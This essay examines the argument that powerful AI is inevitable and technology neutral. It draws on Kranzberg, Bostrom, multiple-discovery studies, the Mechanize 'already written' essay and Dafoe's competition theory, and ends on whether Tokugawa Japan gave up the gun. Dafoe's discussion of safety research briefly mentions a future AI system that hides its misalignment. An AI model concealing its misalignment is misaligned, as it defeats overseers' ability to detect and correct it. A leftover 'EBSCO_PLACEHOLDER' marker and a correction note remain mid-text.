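# "Powerful AI is inevitable and technology is neutral": does the argument support focusing on how AI is used?

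## What the argument says and what would have to be true for it to work

Many people who speak in public about artificial intelligence (AI) believe that powerful AI is coming whatever anyone decides. Many also believe that technology is neither good nor bad in itself, and that everything depends on the people who use it. They conclude from these two beliefs that people should stop arguing about whether to build such systems and work on using them well. "Powerful AI" has no agreed definition. The nearest common term is artificial general intelligence, which Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, take to mean AI that can match or surpass human intelligence across a range of tasks.

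As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. Someone will build powerful AI, whatever any particular person, company or government chooses (the *inevitability claim*).
2. Artefacts carry no moral value, so only their users' acts can be good or bad (the *neutrality thesis*).
3. Therefore attention belongs on how people use AI.

Eric Schmidt, who led Google from 2001 to 2011, came close to this in a speech to graduates of the University of Arizona in May 2026. "The question is not whether AI will shape the world. It will," he said, according to Fox Business' *Eric Schmidt met with boos during University of Arizona commencement speech*. He told them the open question was whether they would have shaped AI. Two months earlier, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, had stated the other premise in an interview with Good Morning America (2026): "technology doesn't wanna be good, and it doesn't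 wanna be bad".

Neither man quite reaches the conclusion, though. To "shape" AI could mean designing it or legislating for it as well as using it, and Cook went on to say that the matter lies in the hands of both the user and the inventor. The columnist Yossi Mekelberg is more open about this. In *AI should be about humans harnessing machines*, he calls technology morally neutral but gives the deciding role to those who invent, introduce and regulate it. All three soften the argument at its weakest step. Lim, in *Discerning the difference*, reports hearing the full version, in which the user alone determines the result, as a canned line at panel discussions and dinner parties.

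### Four meanings of "inevitable"

In its strongest sense, "inevitable" means that powerful AI will arrive whatever anyone does. Fisher and Severini trace this view to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer. In 1983 he published the first claim that a technological "singularity" was bound to come, a point past which machine intelligence changes human life beyond recognition. Vinge thought people could be more certain that it would happen than of how it would happen. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor at Google, has since fitted the history of the universe, from the first chemical structures to the microchip, to a single accelerating curve, and he places the singularity in the mid-2040s. But engineers, investors and governments produced the recent part of that curve by deciding to build things. Anyone who extends the curve assumes that these people will keep making similar decisions,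 so it can hardly show that their decisions make no difference.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more careful claim, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he writes that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He pictures all the capabilities that technology could provide as a large box, and research as sand that people pour into it. Where they pour affects which piles grow first, but the box will fill as long as they keep pouring.

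Bostrom does not present the conjecture as a certainty. Some capabilities might be physically possible but remain out of reach however long people work on them, and some feasible technologies might never be developed even if research continues elsewhere. The conjecture also applies only if research continues, so a reader who expects research to stop one day could accept it without concluding anything about which capabilities people will end up with. It is a claim about *capabilities* in the long run, and does not specify when they will be obtained, who will develop them or how the technology will be designed. Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it.

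A third meaning is "likely, given present incentives". When Vinge returned to the subject in 1993, he added that people had so much to gain from superintelligent machines that they would stop at nothing to have them first. This is a local version of competitive selection, in which military and economic rivalry pushes societies to adopt whatever gives an advantage. It is probably the best reason anyone has for the inevitability claim, since it explains why one company's or one country's restraint might achieve little. But it is a prediction about how people behave under certain conditions, and laws, prices and treaties can change those conditions. Even if no single government can prevent something, all of them together might be able to. Fisher and Severini also point out that belief in the coming transformation creates pressure to get there first, so the prediction helps to make itself true.

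Finally, "inevitable" can mean that a kind of development is certain to happen but its date is not fixed. Bostrom compares this to a journey in which nobody may be able to say where a traveller will be after one hour, though it may be quite predictable that she will have arrived after five. He allows that in a re-run of history the Industrial Revolution might have come at another time and place, or that a slow trickle of invention might have taken its place. The investor Reid Hoffman seems to have something like this in mind for AI. Hoffman (2024) told an audience at the London School of Economics that societies that resist AI only delay their own adoption and lose the chance to shape the technology while it is still forming. He then drew the opposite conclusion from the usual one, that "inevitability does not imply passivity". If the date is open, people can act in the intervening years,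 and whether those years matter depends on what they do.

### Three meanings of "neutral"

On the narrowest reading, "technology is neutral" means that artefacts have no moral value, so a knife deserves no blame for a killing. Joseph Pitt defends this claim, while Langdon Winner disputes it, offering some low bridges near New York as a counterexample. Even if Pitt is right, his claim concerns only where praise and blame belong. A person can agree that knives have no moral value and still be confident that blunter knives would lead to fewer deaths.

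On a much stronger reading, a technology makes no difference to outcomes apart from its user's intentions. The French thinker Jacques Ellul rejected this reading. In a passage quoted in Aberystwyth University's guide to the debate, he answers the familiar example of the knife that can kill, cook or cure by insisting that technique has effects of its own "quite apart from how it is used". Schmidt's speech gives an example. According to the University of Arizona's *Thousands celebrate the newest graduating class at U of A's 162nd Commencement*, he recalled that he and his colleagues had no doubt in the early 1980s that they were building something for the greater good. Yet he also told the graduates that the tools that connect people isolate them too, and that the platforms that gave everyone a voice degraded the public square, though few users can have intended either effect.

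"Neutral" can also mean that a tool serves good and bad ends equally well. This is a factual claim that we have to check tool by tool. It looks roughly true of a translation program and plainly false of some other tools. Lim ranks AI systems from good to bad, with software that helps to read X-rays where doctors are scarce near the good end, and stalkerware and programs for making deepfake pornography at the bad end. Some of his rankings are debatable (he counts voice cloning as inherently bad, which people who have lost their own voices might contest), but such disagreements are about how far each system leans towards good or bad, and hardly anyone would say that all of them serve both equally well. The historian Carroll Pursell, whom the Aberystwyth guide also quotes, adds that people cannot sort good effects from bad ones like white and black marbles, because labour saved for an employer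 is a job destroyed for someone else.

Cook's remark resembles the first half of Kranzberg's much older first law. Kranzberg (1986) stated the law in *Technology and History*, a presidential address to the Society for the History of Technology: "Technology is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral." The first half alone expresses the neutrality thesis, but the second half rejects it. Kranzberg meant that technical developments often have consequences far beyond their immediate purposes, and that the same technology can have quite different results in different settings.

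Kranzberg's example was the insecticide DDT. People sprayed it to protect crops and kill disease-carrying insects, but it also turned out to threaten the food chain of birds and fish. Western industrial countries banned it, since they could afford substitutes, while India kept spraying. Kranzberg cites the World Health Organization as saying that DDT cut malaria in India in the 1950s and 1960s from 100 million cases a year to 15,000, and deaths from 750,000 a year to 1,500.

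Schatzberg and Vinsel (2018), in *Kranzberg's First and Second Laws*, found more than 9,000 Google results for the law but thought Kranzberg's own explanation of it was hardly clear. The complaint is fair, since he uses DDT to illustrate two points without separating them. The damage to birds is evidence against the idea that only intentions matter, because nobody who sprayed DDT intended to harm them. The contrast between India and the West shows that the balance of good and harm depends on circumstances, which a believer in neutrality could accept.

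### Determinists and their critics

The inevitability claim is a special case of technological determinism, the family of views on which technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Middlebury College's *Technological Determinism* separates the claim that technology follows a predictable path beyond cultural or political influence from the claim that it then organises society around its own further development. In the 1960s, the economist Robert Heilbroner gave a moderate version. He argued that inventions come in a roughly fixed sequence, because each depends on the knowledge and skills that earlier ones required, and that machines then alter the material conditions in which people live. Ellul's darker version, from the 1950s, was that technique was becoming the single dominant way of answering every question about what to do. The political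 scientist Winner took up the theme of technology out of control in the 1970s, though his lasting interest was in how designs open some social options and close others.

The argument's first premise, that powerful AI is inevitable, depends on the half of determinism that says technology follows its own path. The other half says that technology organises society. If that is true, as Ellul held, then technology is not neutral, and he said so. A person who makes the argument therefore accepts only the first half. Even so, belief in both inevitability and neutrality is common. The Aberystwyth guide cites the writer Michael Shallis, for whom accepting that technology is neutral *means* accepting the technological imperative. A possible reason is that once people regard machines as inert, they see nothing in them to argue about and let development continue unchecked.

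Social constructivists start from the other end. They belong to science and technology studies, a field that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* recounts, emerged in the 1980s to investigate how social, political and cultural values affect research and innovation. EBSCO_PLACEHOLDER

*[Correction: the bracketed marker just above is a drafting slip and should be deleted. The paragraph continues here.]*

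Constructivists hold that people's demands drive invention. EBSCO's *Technological determinism* gives the example that companies develop new drugs because people are already ill and want treatment. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker made the best-known case for this view in the 1980s, using the bicycle. Athletic young men valued the high-wheeled model for sport, while women and older riders considered it dangerous, and the low-wheeled "safety" bicycle won only after years of competition between designs. Constructivists also object to determinism on political grounds. Dotson (2015) describes its antidemocratic slant as well recognised in the field, since citizens have little reason to deliberate about what they think is unavoidable. The bicycle case shows that the design could have turned out differently, but not that the world could have gone without bicycles, so a determinist who cares only about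 the general capability can accept the whole account.

### The choices that come before use

Upstream choices are the decisions people make before anyone uses a technology. The car shows each kind:

- **Whether and when to build.** Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 held self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Parliament relaxed the regime for light vehicles only in 1896.
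- **In what order.** Ford began selling the Model T in 1908. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, after half a century of mass motoring.
- **To what design.** Fuel companies added lead to petrol for decades. A driver on leaded petrol poisoned the air equally on the way to a hospital and on the way from a bank robbery.
- **By whom.** In the European Union a manufacturer needs official approval for a model before selling it.
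- **Under what rules.** Governments set speed limits, test drivers and require insurance.

Kranzberg notes that once many people had cars, they also needed highways, garages, parking lots, and traffic signals. Where planners provided all of these but no buses, people choose to drive only in a limited sense. The historian Lynn White had said that a new device merely opens a door and compels nobody to enter. Kranzberg extends the image by asking who decides which doors to open, and whether people who have stepped through can turn back.

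### The missing premise

Even if both premises are true, they do not justify setting upstream choices aside. In the same way, seat belts and unleaded petrol could be worth the effort even if cars were inevitable and morally neutral. Let *c* be a set of upstream choices, *B* the event that someone eventually builds powerful AI, and *V* how well things turn out. In its strongest form, the inevitability claim is that P(*B* | *c*) = 1 for every *c*. Setting upstream choices aside requires the expected value E[*V* | *c*] to be the same for every *c*, which the inevitability claim does not imply. Bostrom makes a similar point about his own conjecture: even if people obtain every important capability, the results may depend on the order in which they develop the technologies, on social and legal frameworks, on individual and institutional choices, and on chance.

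The neutrality thesis does not close the gap either. If it is a claim about moral value, it does not affect *V*, which measures what happens to people. If it means that only users' intentions affect outcomes, the upstream choice of who the users will be becomes even more important. Hoffman's favourite precedent, the satellite navigation system GPS, involved such a choice. The American military built GPS for itself. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan promised to open it to civilians, and President Clinton later gave the public its full accuracy. The satellites were coming anyway, but the government still had to decide who could use them.

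A defender can try to repair the argument by claiming that competition determines when powerful AI arrives, how it is designed and who builds it, as well as whether it arrives. This stronger claim would make the argument work, but the completion conjecture doesn't support it, and the defender would need evidence that competition overrides choice on each of those points. Inferring "nothing we do beforehand matters" from "it will happen" alone is a fallacy that ancient philosophers called the idle argument.

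The more modest way to repair the argument is to accept that upstream choices matter but deny that any particular person or institution can affect them, so that work on how AI is used achieves more. That claim may well be true of an engineer whom a laboratory could replace within a week, but false of the government that decides whether the laboratory needs a licence.

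## A start-up's claim that the future of AI is already written

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) come close to claiming that competition determines when and how powerful AI arrives, as well as whether it does. The argument from inevitability needs this stronger claim. They expect much the same technologies to appear in much the same order and form, whatever anyone now chooses. The three founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, and published the essay on its website on 6 October 2025, with an advertisement for software engineers at the end.

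Barnett and colleagues begin with a choice their own company faces. It could build AI agents (systems that pursue a task over many steps with tools, without a person directing each step) that take over entire jobs, or tools that help people do those jobs. They call this a false choice. They argue that agents that replace workers will be so much more useful that somebody will make them, so a company can only decide whether to help speed up their arrival. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water eventually reaches the bottom.

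They argue that each invention depends on earlier ones, so technologies come in an order that nobody chose. Inventors who have never heard of one another often make the same thing at the same time, and societies with no contact arrive at similar tools, which suggests that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They say governments have held a technology back only where something else did the same work about as well and as cheaply. They conclude that full automation is inevitable, because nothing else can do what worker-replacing AI will do. Finally, and much more briefly, they add that full automation is also good, so people should speed it up.

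### Which order?

Nobody could have made a telescope before people learned to grind lenses. Such dependencies are real, but they leave a great deal open. Suppose that one discovery makes four inventions possible, and that none of the four needs any of the others. The four can then arrive in 24 different orders. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, makes this point about weapons: nobody needs bigger arrows in order to build bigger shields. (His title compares the essay with John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who will be saved before they are born. Luke Drago also co-founded a company, Workshop Labs, which builds the kind of AI that he recommends, so both sides of this dispute have something to sell.)

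To show that inventions can come in only one order, Barnett and colleagues need evidence that people invent each thing almost as soon as they can. Their one example from AI is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. They infer from the revenue of the chip designer Nvidia that enough computing power to train a model like it first became available around 2020.

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, described a mechanism that would explain this in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Some insights about neural networks had little effect for a long time because computing was too expensive to apply them. Once computing is very cheap, any doctoral student can experiment, so someone is likely to make a missing breakthrough before long. Each breakthrough therefore has a window of time in which it will probably happen. But the width of that window depends on how quickly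 computing gets cheaper, which depends partly on how much companies decide to spend.

Drago lists decisions that sped up AI development. Google published its paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when keeping it secret might have been more profitable. Donors put a billion dollars into OpenAI when it was a non-profit, without expecting a return. OpenAI released ChatGPT although most people there did not expect it to succeed. Drago concludes that such choices brought general intelligence decades closer. He can't show this, since if Dafoe is right, other people would probably have done something similar a few years later. Even in that case, people's choices would have sped up AI by a few years.

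### Discoveries that several people make

Barnett and colleagues rely most on multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently discover or invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found that they could make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of an almost identical design. Bell's was the fifth filing that day and Gray's the thirty-ninth, and Bell got the patent. The telephone would have arrived whoever got the patent, but an accident of timing helped decide who would own it.

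In a 1922 article that asked whether inventions are inevitable, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz), oxygen (Scheele and Priestley) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented the light bulb in 1879. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, a sociologist could conclude from this that the technology would have emerged even if one of them had never been born.

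Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who held that multiple discovery is "in principle the dominant pattern rather than a subsidiary one". On his view, the discoveries that only one person makes are the ones that need a special explanation. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, noted that this idea was itself a multiple discovery, since Macaulay, Comte, Engels and many others had each come upon it.

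But Merton wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. The essay's account of invention includes the first condition but leaves out the second. Attention is easier to influence than knowledge and tools, because governments, companies and universities decide which problems to pay people to work on. The light bulb suggests that one missing inventor makes little difference when many others are working on the same problem, but it isn't evidence of what would have happened if hardly anyone had been working on it.

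Some of the cases are also weaker than they look. Ogburn and Thomas admitted their most serious difficulty was that one person's contribution was often more complete than another's. They counted Kant's account of how the solar system formed (1755) as the same discovery as Laplace's (1796), though Laplace's had more scientific detail. The claims to the telescope on their list date from 1558 to about 1610. They credited one theorem about hexagons to Pascal in 1639 and to Bessel in 1820, and the laws of heredity to Mendel in 1865 and to three other botanists in 1900. If these are single discoveries made more than once, they are also evidence that a discovery can come decades earlier or later.

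A chance model can reproduce the counts, too. Suppose that the number of people who independently make each possible discovery follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare and unconnected events. If the average is *μ* people per discovery, then the share of possible discoveries that exactly *k* people make is

P(*k*) = e^(−*μ*) *μ*^*k* / *k*!

With *μ* = 1, the model predicts three times as many discoveries with two makers as with three. Ogburn and Thomas's list is close to this, with about 90 entries with two names and about 33 with three, though it has more entries with four or more names than the model predicts. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton has argued since the 1970s that chance models of this kind fit such lists.

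The same model with *μ* = 1 also predicts that people miss 37 per cent of the possible discoveries in the period. A long list of multiple discoveries is therefore compatible with people missing many others. If *μ* is 5, the share they miss falls below 1 per cent. So whether a discovery is close to inevitable depends on how many capable people are trying to make it, which is Merton's second condition.

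Lists of simultaneous discoveries cannot show how common they are, because nobody compiled the lists from a complete record of discoveries. Clancy looks for better evidence in *How common is independent discovery?*. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63 per cent said that other people had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2 per cent said that this had already happened to their current project. If the typical respondent was halfway through a project, it would eventually happen to about 2.5 per cent of projects. In structural biology, where researchers submit almost every new protein model to a shared database, a later study found that more than one team had independently worked on the same or a closely related protein in 2.9 per cent of cases. Disputes at the US patent office over who invented something first imply a rate of about 0.02 per cent.

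Clancy then asks what happens if a researcher abandons an idea. If the chance that someone else publishes it stays at 2 or 3 per cent a year, the probability that nobody publishes it within 20 years is 54 to 67 per cent (0.97^20 to 0.98^20).

He calls this a rough estimate. Rediscovery may look rarer than it would otherwise be, because people who could have rediscovered something usually hear about it first and don't try. More importantly, he thinks people rediscover big ideas more often than ordinary ones. Powerful AI is among the biggest ideas, and many well-funded teams are pursuing it. The low rates are therefore weak evidence against the claim that someone will build it, but much better evidence against the essay's general claim that humanity was always going to develop roughly the technologies it has, in roughly this order.

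### Societies that never met

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the societies of the Americas had developed separately from Europe's for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues point out that the Aztecs, like the Spanish, nevertheless had irrigation, street grids, currency, stone monuments, a monarch and a tax bureaucracy. They say separate civilisations also developed metallurgy, writing and the wheel.

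The wheel is a bad example. Drago notes that people across Mesoamerica knew about wheels but had no carts or wagons, although the Maya built raised and paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable draught animals. Drago answers that people can push carts and wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. Even Ogburn, who thought some inventions were probably inevitable, believed people had very probably invented the wheel in only one place. Drago also mentions Roman concrete, which nobody knew how to make for nearly two thousand years, and a Greek machine for calculating astronomical events, which had no equal for more than a thousand years.

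Barnett and colleagues could reply that the societies without carts lost. Spain conquered the Aztecs, and wheeled vehicles are common in Mexico City today. This is a reasonable answer, since a theory of competition predicts that societies with less effective tools will eventually copy their rivals or submit to them. But if so, the differences between the Aztecs and the Spanish mattered most in 1519, and the essay lists only the similarities. Drago adds that if a defender can always ask for a few more centuries, no evidence could count against the theory.

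Barnett and colleagues also draw an analogy with vertebrates and cephalopods (the group that includes the octopus), which evolved camera-like eyes separately. The capability is similar, but the designs differ in a way that affects what the animal sees. In vertebrates, the nerve fibres run in front of the retina and leave through a gap in it, so every human eye has a blind spot. An octopus has no blind spot because its nerve fibres run behind the retina.

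Twentieth-century politics is a more direct test because it separated scientists who had started with the same knowledge. Clancy describes research on the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and international conferences largely stopped. The subjects of papers on the two sides grew less alike each year until the war ended. In the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that Americans had hardly explored. When the Soviet Union opened up, Persi Diaconis of Harvard found Soviet work on a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years. But Clancy sees no clear sign that the new ideas transformed the quality of American mathematics. Separated communities seem able to work on very different things for decades without either falling far behind.

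Dafoe offers a better defence of the essay's claim in the 80,000 Hours interview. He imagines scientists who explain waves by wind and by stones thrown into the water. Someone else notices that the sea rises and falls with the Moon, but cannot say why. The scientists would be wrong to dismiss this pattern, even though the Moon does not explain every ripple. Similarly, cases like the wheel may be local exceptions to a real long-run tendency. But some of these exceptions lasted for centuries, and a choice that affects the next few decades of AI would matter a great deal to the people who live through them.

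### Restraint and substitutes

Barnett and colleagues accept that governments have restrained some technologies. They argue that many countries could regulate nuclear energy heavily because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric power were available instead. They consider the real test to be a technology with no good substitute, and they choose nuclear weapons. They also cite Catholic monarchies that tried to control the printing press, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, which smugglers evaded, and the American government's attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years. They explain human cloning, an apparent exception, by saying that it would take decades or longer to give anyone much of an advantage.

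Governments tried to stop the spread of printing, machinery and encryption, which already existed and which people could copy or smuggle. Their failure shows how hard this is, but it is weak evidence about whether governments could prevent the development of something that nobody has built yet and that requires enormous amounts of specialised equipment.

Drago complains that Barnett and colleagues narrow their claim during the essay. They first say that technologies appear almost spontaneously once their prerequisites exist, but by this point they say so only of technologies that offer a quick and overwhelming advantage. He also thinks the narrower claim is impossible to refute, since anyone can say afterwards that a technology people gave up never offered such an advantage. Barnett and colleagues could answer that the narrower claim is all they need, and that they made their prediction about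 AI in advance. That is a fair answer, but the prediction then depends on the claim that AI has no adequate substitute.

Whether a technology has a good substitute depends partly on earlier choices. Drago points out that fossil fuels once had no good substitute either. Governments subsidised renewable energy while it was still uncompetitive, producers learned to make it more cheaply as they made more of it, and it now competes with fossil fuels on cost. The start-up could reply that incentives still decided the outcome, because renewables spread only once they were cheap, but the subsidies helped make them cheap. If restraint works only where substitutes exist, people who want restraint have a reason to develop substitutes early.

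It is less clear that worker-replacing AI could have one. Barnett and colleagues compare giving a cleaner a better vacuum with using a robot that cleans alone. The cleaner still has to be there, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without anyone. Drago hopes that AI tools for individuals, together with powerful systems for narrow tasks such as predicting protein structures, could compete with worker-replacing AI. He admits that this is very speculative, and he relies partly on the weakness of the AI agents of 2025, which later agents have surpassed. For work in which a person's involvement mainly slows things down, Barnett and colleagues seem to have the better long-run argument.

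### What a delay looks like

Even so, Barnett and colleagues say that barriers "will only delay the inevitable". An example written for this report, with invented numbers, shows how much they concede by accepting that barriers cause delay.

Suppose five teams work independently on the same machine, each with a constant success rate of 0.1 a year, so that each team alone would take ten years on average. The rates of independent teams add up, so the combined rate *Λ* is 0.5 a year and the expected wait for the first success is 1/*Λ*, or 2 years. The chance that at least one team has succeeded by year *t* is 1 − e^(−*Λt*).

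| | Combined rate per year | Expected wait | Chance of success within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five teams work normally | 0.5 | 2 years | 92% |
| One team withdraws | 0.4 | 2.5 years | 86% |
| A shortage halves every team's rate | 0.25 | 4 years | 71% |

In all three rows, the chance of success approaches 100 per cent as time passes, so success is inevitable, but the expected date varies by a factor of two.

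The replaceability argument ("if I do not build it, someone else will, so my building it makes no difference") is nearly right when many teams are competing. If the example had fifty teams instead of five, each needing a hundred years on average, the expected wait would still be 2 years, but one team's withdrawal would lengthen it by only about fifteen days. A shortage that halved every team's rate would still double the wait to 4 years. One company's restraint would therefore cause little delay, but a rule or shortage that affects every company could cause as much delay as it would with five teams.

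Real teams copy each other, and engineers who leave one often join another, so a withdrawal might cause less delay than the example suggests. If computing keeps getting cheaper, the teams' rates will rise over time and shorten the delays further. But a leading team's withdrawal could cause a longer delay than an average team's.

Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, accepts much of the essay's determinism but rejects its conclusion. Some water stays in mountain lakes instead of reaching the sea, and some ice has remained frozen for more than a million years. Keller also argues that how an outcome comes about matters even when the outcome is inevitable. Britain was going to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

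### Can people change the order?

If people can delay technologies, they can delay some more than others. Differential technological development is the attempt to do this deliberately, so that protective technologies come before dangerous ones. Drago considers it the main alternative to the essay's fatalism. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the idea was very important but that there were good reasons to doubt that it was feasible.

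His best example is the seat belt. It does not depend on the engine, so people could have designed it before the car and had it ready when cars began to spread. People could also develop a vaccine before a disease arrives, or make a safer substitute cheap before society commits to the dangerous one.

This is difficult because somebody has to identify two viable paths, and anyone who could do that reliably could also make a great deal of money from it. They then have to predict where each path leads, including the later technologies that grow out of it. Finally, they have to choose work that other people would not have done anyway. Dafoe also suspects that people often exaggerate how far early choices lock in a technology, because the path that won was frequently the more practical one from the start.

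AI safety research illustrates the last difficulty. Researchers who worried about advanced AI helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. Companies needed something like this to make AI assistants that customers would want, so Dafoe suggests that without the safety researchers it might have arrived only about two years later. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, worries that the technique made AI more useful and so may have sped up the development that its inventors wanted to make safer. Dafoe still thinks that safety research is a very good bet, but he would direct it to problems that the market will not solve *in time*, such as a future system that hides its misalignment.

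These doubts apply more strongly to projects that require more foresight. The designer of a seat belt only has to foresee that vehicles will crash, but somebody who wants to steer the whole economy towards AI that assists workers, as Drago does, has to be right about what is technically possible, what will be competitive and how society will respond. The late arrival of the seat belt also shows that the market does not always supply protection soon enough.

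### The case for hurrying

Since Barnett and colleagues accept that delay may be possible, inevitability gives them no reason to speed anything up. Their case for speed needs the separate claim that automation is good and that having it sooner is better. They expect it to bring material abundance, medical cures that extend billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. Keller objects that this part of the essay lists possibilities without arguing for them.

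A serious argument for moving quickly is that if automation would cure diseases, people will die because of a delay. Keller agrees, and wants self-driving cars to spread quickly because they could save millions of lives. But Keller also thinks that a faster transition gives society less time to prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks and engineered plagues. The best speed depends on how the harm from delay compares with the harm from moving faster, and the answer may be different for a self-driving car than for a system that can do every job.

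Drago quotes an article from earlier in 2025 in which Barnett, who co-wrote the essay, put the chance that human wages would fall below subsistence level at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. This does not contradict the essay, because people could live on investments, charity or government payments. Mechanize has argued that they would, since rich countries already redistribute a great deal of income. Drago replies that governments do this partly because they depend on their citizens' work. He points to countries that live on oil revenue, where rulers often neglect a population whose labour they don't need. Barnett had also acknowledged that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or revolution. Whether automation goes well therefore depends heavily on political arrangements that would have to be in place before most people lost their bargaining power, which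 is a reason to care about when automation happens.

Drago also asks why anyone would recruit engineers for something inevitable. The start-up has a good answer, which is that it is hiring people to make it happen sooner. But then it can't treat its contribution as negligible when asked about the harm. In the example with five teams, a sixth would bring the expected date forward by four months. The sixth team deserves some of the credit if those four months save lives, and some of the blame if they leave a government without time to prepare.

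## Japan's guns and the arrival of American steamships

Barnett and colleagues assume that societies either copy their more effective rivals or lose to them. Allan Dafoe, who later joined Google DeepMind, tried to explain why in his doctoral research on technological determinism. He accepts Lynn White's image of technology opening a door, but told 80,000 Hours that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

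Suppose several neighbouring kingdoms fight with bows, and a trader offers them muskets. At first each king can refuse. Then one king buys muskets, wins some battles and collects taxes from the land he has taken. His neighbours can buy muskets too, or keep their bows and probably lose more land to him. Either way, most of the region ends up under kings who use muskets, even if all but one of them disliked the idea. This process is called competitive selection, and it applies equally to firms that compete for customers.

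People make many choices about technology without facing this kind of pressure, so Dafoe distinguishes several levels of selection. What two people build in a workshop depends mostly on their own ideas. If they want it to spread, they need money, and they need more powerful groups to leave them alone. A whole society needs enough resources to sustain its way of life and enough strength to hold off its neighbours. In his thesis, Dafoe put the environment above economic and military competition, because a society can beat all its rivals and still live in a way that its environment cannot support.

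A choice can therefore last a long time at one level before it fails at a higher one. Dafoe's example, which he takes from the historian Thomas Hughes, is Britain's electricity supply. Local power stations under local control suited British ideas about democracy, and they survived until the extra cost became too great and the country moved to a national grid. (Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War, though Parliament had ordered a grid in 1926.)

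Governments also respond to wars they only expect. Dafoe compares them to aircraft designers, who test wings in a wind tunnel to avoid crashing a series of aeroplanes. A government that can imagine losing a war may reform its army and industry without having lost one.

This makes the theory hard to test. A historian who reads the minutes of a cabinet meeting will find ministers talking about progress or national greatness, and may reasonably conclude that these ideas explain what the ministers did. Dafoe thinks this is why close-up studies of technology usually find choice, while studies of long periods usually find determinism. War is rare in most decades but common over several centuries. The pattern has exceptions. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns that military historians, who often write about single battles and commanders, can slip into determinist explanations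 without noticing. Still, both kinds of study could be right about their own timescale.

### The story as Dafoe tells it

Dafoe chose Japan because he wanted an example of a society that went against what competition seemed to require, then changed course under pressure that anyone could see.

In 1543, Portuguese traders sheltered from a storm at the Japanese island of Tanegashima. The island's lord bought two of their matchlock muskets and ordered a swordsmith to copy them, according to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism (MLIT). Japan was in a long civil war, and its lords adopted the weapon within a few decades. *Guns and Government* (Morillo, 1995) compares the military changes that followed with similar ones in sixteenth-century Europe, where rulers were also fighting their neighbours.

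The war ended with the Tokugawa shogunate, a military government that ruled from 1603 until the 1860s. In Dafoe's account, the shoguns restored the samurai to the top of society and "uninvented" the gun by gathering everyone who knew how to make firearms in one place and paying them not to make any, until people forgot how to make them.

In 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived with steamships to open Japan to trade. He demonstrated his cannon and told the Japanese that he would return the next year with more ships. Fifteen years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration. The new government under the emperor then sent people abroad to learn everything they could about Western industry. Dafoe concludes that Japan really had chosen a different path, but could stay on it only as long as the Western powers let it.

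### Did Japan give up the gun?

The idea that Japan abandoned firearms comes from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), a book by Noel Perrin, who taught English at Dartmouth College. According to a Kirkus review from that year, Perrin argued that the Japanese mastered and improved the gun, then gave it up for more than 200 years after 1637. In a passage that the Nippon Foundation reproduces, he recommends Japan's experiment as a model for a world trying to control nuclear weapons.

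Historians of Japan have rejected the thesis since the 1980s. Enomoto (2018) collects their evidence in *Giving Up the Gun?*, an article named after Perrin's book. In 1588 the warlord Hideyoshi Toyotomi ordered peasants to hand over their weapons, including firearms. But the second article of his decree mentioned only swords, and officials enforced the decree mainly to stop peasants from carrying swords, which marked out the warrior class. Peasants kept guns to shoot the boars, deer and monkeys that ate their crops.

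According to surviving counts, peasants in the main parts of the Kumamoto domain had 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641, four years after the Japanese had supposedly turned against guns. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors only 200. On one mountain, 955 households owned 436 guns in 1745, and the number of guns had risen to 586 by 1836.

Perrin's date of 1637 fits the evidence especially poorly. That winter about 14,000 peasants rebelled at Shimabara and Amakusa, in one of the few uprisings of the period in which both sides shot to kill. A local lord confiscated 324 firearms from the surviving rebels in his domain. The government removed him for failing to prevent the revolt, and in 1639 his successor gave the guns back.

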